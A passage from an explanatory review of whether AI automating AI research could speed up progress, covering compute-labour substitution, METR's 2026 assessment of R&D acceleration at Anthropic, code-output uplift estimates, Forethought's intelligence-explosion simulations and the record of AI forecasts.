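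*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes measuring directly how well labour can make up for scarce compute. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they achieve. It could also test how many methods developed on small models work on large ones. Only a few developers have enough compute to run these experiments at the frontier. The results would also describe human researchers, and a future AI system might make better use of a small budget.

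Company records could also help. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute developers use to run AI systems that do research, compute they cannot use for experiments. They think the shape of the production function is still unknown, partly because nobody understands how human and AI researchers differ. Even without knowing the whole function, a company could measure how much its research output changes when its models improve a little. Repeating that measurement with each new model would show whether a bottleneck was starting to slow research.

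### What if compute grows more slowly?

Compute has grown quickly so far, so σ has mattered less than it would with a fixed number of chips. That may change if long construction times slow this growth. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects the largest data centres to take several years to build, including four to five years for one of Meta's.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. Their rule is simple:

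future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would also grow half as fast. Its doubling time, which averaged seven months from 2019 to 2025, would become 14 months.

The rule depends on the assumption that algorithms improve only through experiment compute, so extra human or AI labour makes no difference. It also depends on experiment and training compute growing at the same rate, and on the time horizon rising by the same proportion each time effective training compute doubles.

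Whitfill and colleagues tested the last assumption on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Ten times the training compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and a single slope fitted both families well. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, partly because developers had not increased the training data in proportion to model size.

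For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. On that path, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If the levelling off in the largest models is real, the delays are longer still, and week-long tasks at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

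The dates are probably too late, because the time horizon has grown much faster since 2023 than the forecast trend. If that pace continues, models will pass more of these milestones before compute growth slows, and the delays will be shorter.

Including labour in the model changes the result only slightly, as long as labour means human researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added staff, halving compute growth reduced the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, because staff numbers grow too slowly to make up the difference.

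AI labour could grow much faster. With a σ of 1 and Ho and Whitfill's weights, a company with half the experiment compute it had planned would need four times as much labour to do the same amount of research. The price of a given standard of AI work has recently been falling more than fourfold each year, so once AI can do the research well enough, it could make up for a moderate shortage of chips. With a σ of 0.71, it could do so only for a while. In either case, the company would also have less compute for its training runs, so its researchers would have to find improvements faster to keep capabilities growing at the same rate.

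## Has AI labour already changed the pace?

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying whether AI was already speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably comes from AI.

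That conclusion concerns acceleration, which is how much faster models improve than in an earlier period, whatever the cause. Uplift is how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it, and Anthropic's staff estimate their own uplift at about 12-fold. A 12-fold uplift and a twofold acceleration could therefore both be true.

### How METR measured it

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys and records of spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests for data.

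The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is of little use over several years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. METR found that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

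The unreleased models affect this result. Anthropic had previously published an estimate of 1.7 alongside its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Data from the public models alone could also fit a single jump in the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer models make a lasting change more plausible.

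Other versions of the analysis give different answers, some of which Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1–2.9 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

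The second row has a wide range because an index of this kind has no natural unit. Nobody can say whether going from 20% to 40% on an easy test is as much progress as going from 20% to 40% on a hard one, so the index needs an assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks. A different assumption can make recent progress look larger or smaller relative to older progress, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows only for errors in each model's score, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which assumption to use.

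METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team agreed with it, though not everyone did.

The baseline for this ratio is also uncertain. METR thinks Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger. If a normal pace for those years was 25% faster than Anthropic's, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The estimate that includes other developers' models is also below 1.9, which would fit this explanation.

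The index also mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, which METR lists among the reasons its figure could be too high. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration across the field, at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, and also warned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR says its figure could also be too low, partly because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

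### How much of it comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, and that growth helped produce the old pace, so compute could explain the faster pace only if its growth had sped up.

Several factors besides AI labour could explain the acceleration. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. A better training method could also raise the pace, as reasoning models apparently did in 2024. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but its subjective estimate is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

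Taken together, the two estimates give AI a smaller effect than the headline figure. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without the extra help from AI, the pace would have been about 1.18 times the old one, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same sum gives 1.2 for an acceleration of 1.3, and 2.1 for an acceleration of 3. (All of this is relative to 2024 and 2025, when AI already gave researchers some help, so the comparison with having no AI at all would come out somewhat higher.)

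Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research as an assistant and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions, though there are signs that such contributions will soon matter more. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more.

METR had reason to expect a smaller acceleration than it found, because of diminishing returns and the need for compute. The blogger thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The result is more credible because a sceptical team reached it after seeing the internal data.

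### Evidence the public cannot see

However, outsiders cannot repeat METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose which of its conclusions depended on the missing evidence, and it acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement published in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

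METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But METR depends on AI companies for access to their models and data.

Anthropic's public estimate was lower than METR's, even though a company about to sell shares might want to look fast, which is a reason to be wary of figures from its own data. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in its models.

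METR also read the private version of that report, whose central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, but a doubling has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

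### Why 12 at a desk can be 2 for a company

The 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, those using the most capable internal model in October said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put so little effort into their answers.

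Anthropic's earlier surveys had similar problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and pointed to its own research showing that people judge their speed-up badly. In METR's 2025 trial, for example, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

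In a follow-up trial, METR (2026) found that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in 2025, but considers its data too unreliable to show by how much.

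In March 2026, the median answer in Anthropic's own survey was a fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one possible meaning of this, which is that Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain of that kind very unlikely.

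#### Speed is not value

Even an accurate report of how much faster people work may overstate how much more they achieve. In a survey by METR (2026), participants said AI made them three times as fast at the median, but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. They estimated that this multiplier was 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and forecast that it would be 2.5 in March 2027.

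Part of the gap arises because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose an employee takes half an hour with AI to make a project diagram that would have taken ten hours by hand. The employee is 20 times as fast at that task. But if the diagram is only as useful as one hour of the employee's ordinary work, the employee was only twice as productive as usual during that half-hour.

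#### Most jobs have slow parts

AI also speeds up some parts of a job more than others. A project might need five hours of coding and five hours of reading, discussion and planning. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the coding takes 25 minutes, but the whole project still takes nearly five and a half hours. The researcher therefore finishes only 1.8 times as many projects in the same time.

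Experiments also need compute, so research speeds up less than researchers do. Greenblatt suggests that the pace of research rises with researchers' effective speed to the power of 0.55, and with compute to the power of 0.45. By that rule, a true 12-fold uplift in everything researchers do would make research 3.9 times as fast. With the weight of one third that Ho and Whitfill gave to labour, it would be only 2.3 times as fast, which is close to METR's result. A large uplift is therefore compatible with a twofold acceleration, but this doesn't make the emoji polls more reliable.

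### What eight times as much code implies

Code output is easier to measure than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did on average from 2021 to 2024. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from this figure how much more research each person was doing.

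Kwa's simplest model divides a researcher's job into coding and everything else, and assumes that AI helps only with coding:

uplift = M^β

M is the increase in code output, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa assumed β was one half, which gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. In this model, that is as valuable as having every researcher work 2.8 times as fast at everything.

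The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work. The same production function that economists use for labour and compute also allows other values, but Kwa found that they barely change the answer.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
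| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In the second row, coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other, so when coding gets faster, researchers move to whatever work is now slowing them down and spend only a third as much time coding as before. To write eight times as much code, they must code about 23 times as fast, and they also have far more time for everything else. In the fourth row, extra code is a good substitute for other work, so researchers spend most of the week coding, and coding less than five times as fast as before is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out.

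This is partly luck. Kwa showed that the answer is least sensitive to the elasticity when M is about 7.4 (e²), and Anthropic's figure was close to that.

The figure also sets a lower limit on the elasticity. If coding and other work had to go together in fixed proportions, researchers who moved all their coding time to other work could at most double that work. They would then need at most twice as much code, so an eightfold increase would be impossible.

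The uplift estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa chose based on what the people he asked thought was reasonable. If researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and if they spent 70%, it gives 4.3. The uplift is below two if the share is below one third.

#### When a line of code is worth less

Kwa also considered that AI may speed up routine code much more than important code. If AI speeds up routine code 9.4-fold but important code only 2.1-fold, for example, the uplift is 2.3. Across the cases Kwa found plausible, the uplift ranged from 2.3 to 2.7.

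That still assumes a line of code does as much as it used to, but AI may write longer programs for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers with usable data added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing by 1.8 reduces the eightfold increase in code to about 4.4-fold, and lowers the uplift in Kwa's more careful model to between 1.8 and 2.1.

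Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The model accounts for this only if people stop writing extra code once it is no longer worth their time. If they write it because using AI is fun or because their company encourages them to, the estimate is too high.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thought these problems could be large enough to overturn the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has very little value, the eightfold increase is closer to a 2.5-fold increase in useful code. The simple formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible, but objected to relying so heavily on one measurement.

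On the other hand, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2 if AI made the rest of the job just 1.3 times as fast. Kwa considered about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for the uplift from coding agents alone.

One reader of Kwa's post said that AI let them test more product ideas at a lower cost, but that they found good ones about as often as before. Extra code can fail to matter if good ideas are scarce, because it mainly makes it cheaper to rule out bad ones.

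#### From uplift to acceleration

Under Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 2.8 would make Anthropic's research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. So Kwa could estimate an uplift above two even though Anthropic had said in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

The same calculation can estimate uplift from the pace of progress. If AI has made progress 1.6 times as fast, as METR's figures imply, the uplift would be about 2.4 with Greenblatt's weights and about 4 with Ho and Whitfill's. Kwa's estimate of 2.5, which comes from different data, falls in this range. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because Kwa's figure is for the second quarter and METR's is for October, when Anthropic had better models.

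### Who writes the code and who leads the research?

Anthropic later reported much larger figures. According to its October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Kwa's method works badly with 45 times as much code. The simple formula gives an uplift of 6.7, but the estimate depends heavily on the elasticity. It is about 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 12 at an elasticity of 2. With eight times as much code, the estimate barely changed with the elasticity, but that was a coincidence.

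Even an uplift of 3.7 would double the pace by Greenblatt's rule, which is more than AI's contribution according to METR's figures. Timing may explain some of the difference, since METR's 1.9 describes the whole year after October 2025. But much of the new code is probably longer than necessary, or of little use to research. The third-quarter figure also covers engineers in general, many of whom may work on products.

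Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research and development work Claude leads, which bears more directly on pace. Based on ratings by its own models, it put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. If supervision took no time, handing over 26% of their work would let them do the rest about 1.35 times as fast. That is less than the 1.6-times speed-up from METR's figures, so AI must also have helped with the work that people still lead, as Anthropic's staff told METR.

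The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may matter more than the 26% itself. But a model that rates work by models could miss the same errors they do, and leading a project is less clearly defined than writing a line of code.

### More code, but how much more software?

The same gap between activity and results appears outside AI laboratories. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

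If coding is half of the work, then under Kwa's simple formula 2.8 times as much code would yield about 1.7 times as much output. The study found only 1.3 times as many releases. Coding may be a smaller part of making software than of AI research, since someone also has to test a product, decide what it should do, and find people who want it. Companies can also put more into each release, so the number of releases may understate the gain.

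An improvement in AI research doesn't need to find customers before it counts, so writing more code could produce more progress inside an AI laboratory than elsewhere. But METR's results still indicate that progress increases far less than code output does.

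## How fast could capabilities grow if AI did the research?

The twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic happened while people still led most of the research. Several models estimate what would happen if AI took over the rest. They use many of the inputs from earlier sections but combine them differently, and they don't all estimate the same thing.

### A company with no human researchers

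Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) simulates a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company gets no additional chips, and it never pauses to check that the new systems are safe or to let people catch up.

Progress comes from the feedback loop described earlier, in which better software lets the same chips do more AI research. In the simulation, a doubling of software is an improvement that helps research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, or four times a year, and that it accounts for half of all AI progress. A year of AI progress at the recent pace is therefore equivalent to eight software doublings.

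The result depends on four numbers:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once AI takes over. The range is 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limit is how far software can improve before it can get no better. The range is 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.
- The parallel returns, p, describe how much a larger AI workforce speeds up research. The median is 0.3, which means that doubling the workforce makes progress about 1.2 times as fast.

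One equation then gives the time each doubling takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. But r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so any acceleration eventually ends.

With the median values, the first doubling takes 11 days instead of three months. The pace peaks after less than five months, at nearly 11 times the recent pace of software progress, and then falls. Over the year, software doubles about 35 times, equivalent to 4.4 years of AI progress.

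Davidson and Houlden then drew all four numbers at random from their ranges, many times over.

| AI progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and o3 came three years after ChatGPT. Allowing time to retrain models barely changes the percentages. If AI takes over the research gradually instead of all at once, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, probably because that version also assumes a higher r and a more distant limit.

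#### Where the inputs come from

The percentages are only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate them, and Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact figures. For the initial speed-up, AI researchers' answers in interviews implied that software would improve 10 times as fast, or 28 times as fast when they considered each source of speed separately. A simple formula that weights labour and compute equally gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

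They start with an r of 1.4, the estimate for computer vision, and adjust it five times. The largest adjustment doubles r, because more efficient training produces more capable models as well as cheaper ones. Without it, r would be 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down from the start.

The limit is the least certain input. A person's lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10²⁴ FLOP, and Forethought assumes that the first AI able to do all the research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement, give or take a factor of 100.

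Software could then improve further, because human learning is far from ideal. People take in little data for the size of their brains, and those who become AI researchers spend much of their youth on subjects like poetry and history. Davidson and Houlden multiply guesses about several such factors to get a further gain of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. The largest historical gain they cite is about 100-fold over three years, in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

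### Which assumptions make the acceleration last?

The next table changes one number at a time in Forethought's equation and keeps the others at their medians. The last column shows how much AI progress the company makes before the pace starts to fall.

| Changed assumption | AI progress in the first year | AI progress before the pace falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 years | 1.8 years |
| Initial speed-up of 2 | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |
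| Initial speed-up of 32 | 6.7 years | 1.8 years |
| r of 0.4 | 1.0 year | None |
| r of 3.6 | 11 years (the limit) | 7.9 years |
| Limit 6 years away | 3.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Limit 16 years away | 5.2 years | 2.7 years |

The initial speed-up has a large effect on the first year but none on how far the acceleration goes, which depends only on r and the limit. The pace starts to fall when r drops to 1, after a fraction 1 − 1/r of the distance to the limit, using the starting value of r. This is a sixth of the way if r starts at 1.2 and nearly three quarters if it starts at 3.6. The parallel returns hardly matter at the median r, since the first year brings between 4.3 and 4.6 years of progress across their whole range.

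If r is 0.4, the company still gets its eightfold speed-up on the first day, but within nine months software is improving more slowly than it did before AI took over the research. Someone who saw only the first few weeks could easily mistake the speed-up for the start of a lasting acceleration.

All these rows assume that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. If it were 0.71, with equal weights, 900 times as much labour would increase research output less than fivefold, and more labour alone could never increase it more than 5.7-fold. Nearly all the gain would come when research was automated. After that, ideas would keep getting harder to find while research output barely grew.

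Better software might also stretch the supply of experiments, which Forethought's equations leave out. Suppose that each doubling of software multiplies the amount of AI labour by 2^δ and the number of useful experiments that the same chips can run by 2^γ. With an elasticity of 1, progress accelerates if

(labour's weight × δ) + (experiments' weight × γ) > β

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At Davidson and Houlden's medians, both weights are 0.3 and β is 0.25. Their model sets δ to 1 and γ to 0, so the left side is 0.30, just enough for acceleration. If γ were 0.5, it would be 0.45, and the acceleration would be much stronger. If γ stayed at 0 and δ were 0.8, it would be 0.24, and progress would slow down from the start.

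No earlier technology did the research that improved it, so there is no historical value of δ to borrow.

The benefit of better algorithms might also depend on training compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an algorithmic improvement helps only if the company has enough training compute to use it. If compute stopped growing, capabilities would rise only until the company had the best algorithms its compute could use, even if AI researchers kept finding better ones. Real algorithms probably depend less on scale than this, but the more they depend on it, the less a company with fixed compute gains from automating its research.

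### Is the feedback already strong enough?

A simulation that starts from full automation cannot show whether present conditions are enough for progress to keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues address this by multiplying three responses, each of which a company could in principle measure:

(efficiency's response to research) × (research's response to capability) × (capability's response to efficiency) > 1

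If the product is above 1, progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in compute or human labour.

They set the first response to 1 because training efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the third response, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same kind of index METR used at Anthropic. Doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points to its score, and they assume that doubling training efficiency does the same. This makes the third response about 6.5 in their units.

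The least known is the middle response, which is how much more research gets done when the models improve by one point. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence about it, so they could only work out how large it would need to be to meet the condition, which is about 0.15, or 15% more research per point. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research 15% more productive.

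Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points.

Even this is probably too high. Staff tend to overestimate their uplift, and by Greenblatt's rule from the previous section, a fourfold uplift would make research only about 2.1 times as fast, or roughly 5% per point.

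However, the threshold is no more certain than the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold instead. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort were growing ninefold a year, each point would have to add about 30%.

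Company budgets offer another way to estimate the missing response. If a company spends its research money efficiently, the response equals the share of the research budget it spends running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of a one-point gain relative to running more copies. Existing estimates put that value at 0.15 to 0.3, so the response could reach 0.15 only if running AI researchers took up at least half of the research budget. Nobody outside the companies knows this share, but a company could publish it without revealing how its models work.

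The effect of capability gains on research has also been growing. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over the past two years may therefore understate how much the next few points of capability will help.

#### A narrow acceleration

The feedback needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, such as writing code and optimising a score, so the condition could be met without AI getting better at everything faster and faster. Cunningham and colleagues think these narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the broad abilities that most jobs require. A narrow acceleration could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while progress remained slow in work that is hard to check.

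Their calculation also leaves out the extra revenue that better models earn. That revenue pays for more chips and data, which can speed up progress even if the software feedback is too weak to sustain itself. They expect this second feedback loop to work more slowly.

### What if some research always needs people?

In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the research, though their share keeps shrinking. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability are both above 1. The central estimates were 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

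The difference between these estimates is easier to see in terms of what one doubling of all past research would achieve. It would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, when anything below twofold is too little to sustain the acceleration. It would also automate enough tasks to raise the ceiling on research output about 11-fold. (The ceiling is what the company could do with unlimited AI labour, so actual output would rise much less.)

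The capability condition still holds after any single change within Tadepalli's ranges. Returns are still 1.35 even if research tasks cannot substitute for each other, and about 1.4 if long tasks make up the largest plausible share of the work. The same is not true of efficiency, where returns range from 0.5 with the slowest plausible efficiency progress to 2.3 with the fastest. They also fall to 0.8 if research staff have been growing at the top of the estimated range, because the same progress then took more effort.

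The simulations follow the same pattern. Efficiency alone prevented a lasting acceleration in 37% of them, capability alone in 7%, and both together in another 7%. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, but in none of the fifth with the slowest.

These results are limited because the model doesn't fully represent two possibilities. If AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would count that only as extra efficiency at that task. The model also cannot describe a company that no longer needs human researchers, so its results don't contradict Forethought's simulation.

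METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also assumes that some work always remains for people, but it estimates when automation will reach 99%. In its model, the share of research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as software improves, approaching 100% without reaching it. People do the rest, so if AI can do a share f of the work almost instantly, labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive, which is 10 times at 90% automation and 100 times at 99%. With equal weights on labour and compute, a 100-fold gain in labour productivity alone would make research output ten times as large.

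The author spent only about 15 hours building the model and writing it up, so the date is a rough guide. Unlike this model, the more elaborate one from Kokotajlo and Lifland's group has a curve for coding that can pass 100%, so the last human tasks can disappear. Between 90% and 99% automation, each task that AI takes over has a larger effect than the one before, so it matters a lot whether progress stalls at the last few per cent.

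### What do forecasters expect now?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel thinks automated research will then produce so much progress in one year that AI will equal the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but revised that estimate largely after seeing AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check.

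Forethought's results make several years of progress in one year plausible after full automation, but they don't show when automation will happen or whether success in mathematics will carry over to all of AI research. One reader objected that AI was nowhere near this useful in a real job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed that models are less productive because they still lack basic learning abilities.

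Ege Erdil, who co-wrote several of the studies in earlier sections, expects a longer wait. In a debate published on 27 November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves AI better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

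Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That date isn't directly comparable with Patel's 2030, because full automation probably includes physical work. (For 2027, Erdil expects robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.)

The view of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is closer to Kokotajlo's. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

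In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan also takes self-improving AI seriously, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

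This view is mostly compatible with rapid growth in capabilities, since a company could have a far better model long before hospitals or courts knew how to use it. It conflicts with the fastest forecasts only if organisational limits also apply inside AI companies. They might, because people there still have to decide what to build and whether a new model is safe, and Forethought assumes that these decisions cause no delay.

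### How good were earlier forecasts?

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

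| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

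Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years.

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume progress will return to its slower pre-2024 pace. It is weaker evidence that today's forecasts are also too slow, because many of the misses share one cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too slow. Todd had corrected for this by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more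 accurate.

The forecasting record also mostly covers revenue and tests with clear answers. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Some forecasters overestimated progress. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked this scenario, which they had helped write, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the same transition would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029.

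A forecasting model can have mostly sound assumptions and still give a poor date. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, the source of Karnofsky's numbers, also estimated when developers would have enough compute for human-level AI, and put that around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of her assumptions held up, including the importance of compute, but that the date now looks about 20 years too late. In 2023, Tom Davidson added AI's help with research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, but even that now seems late.

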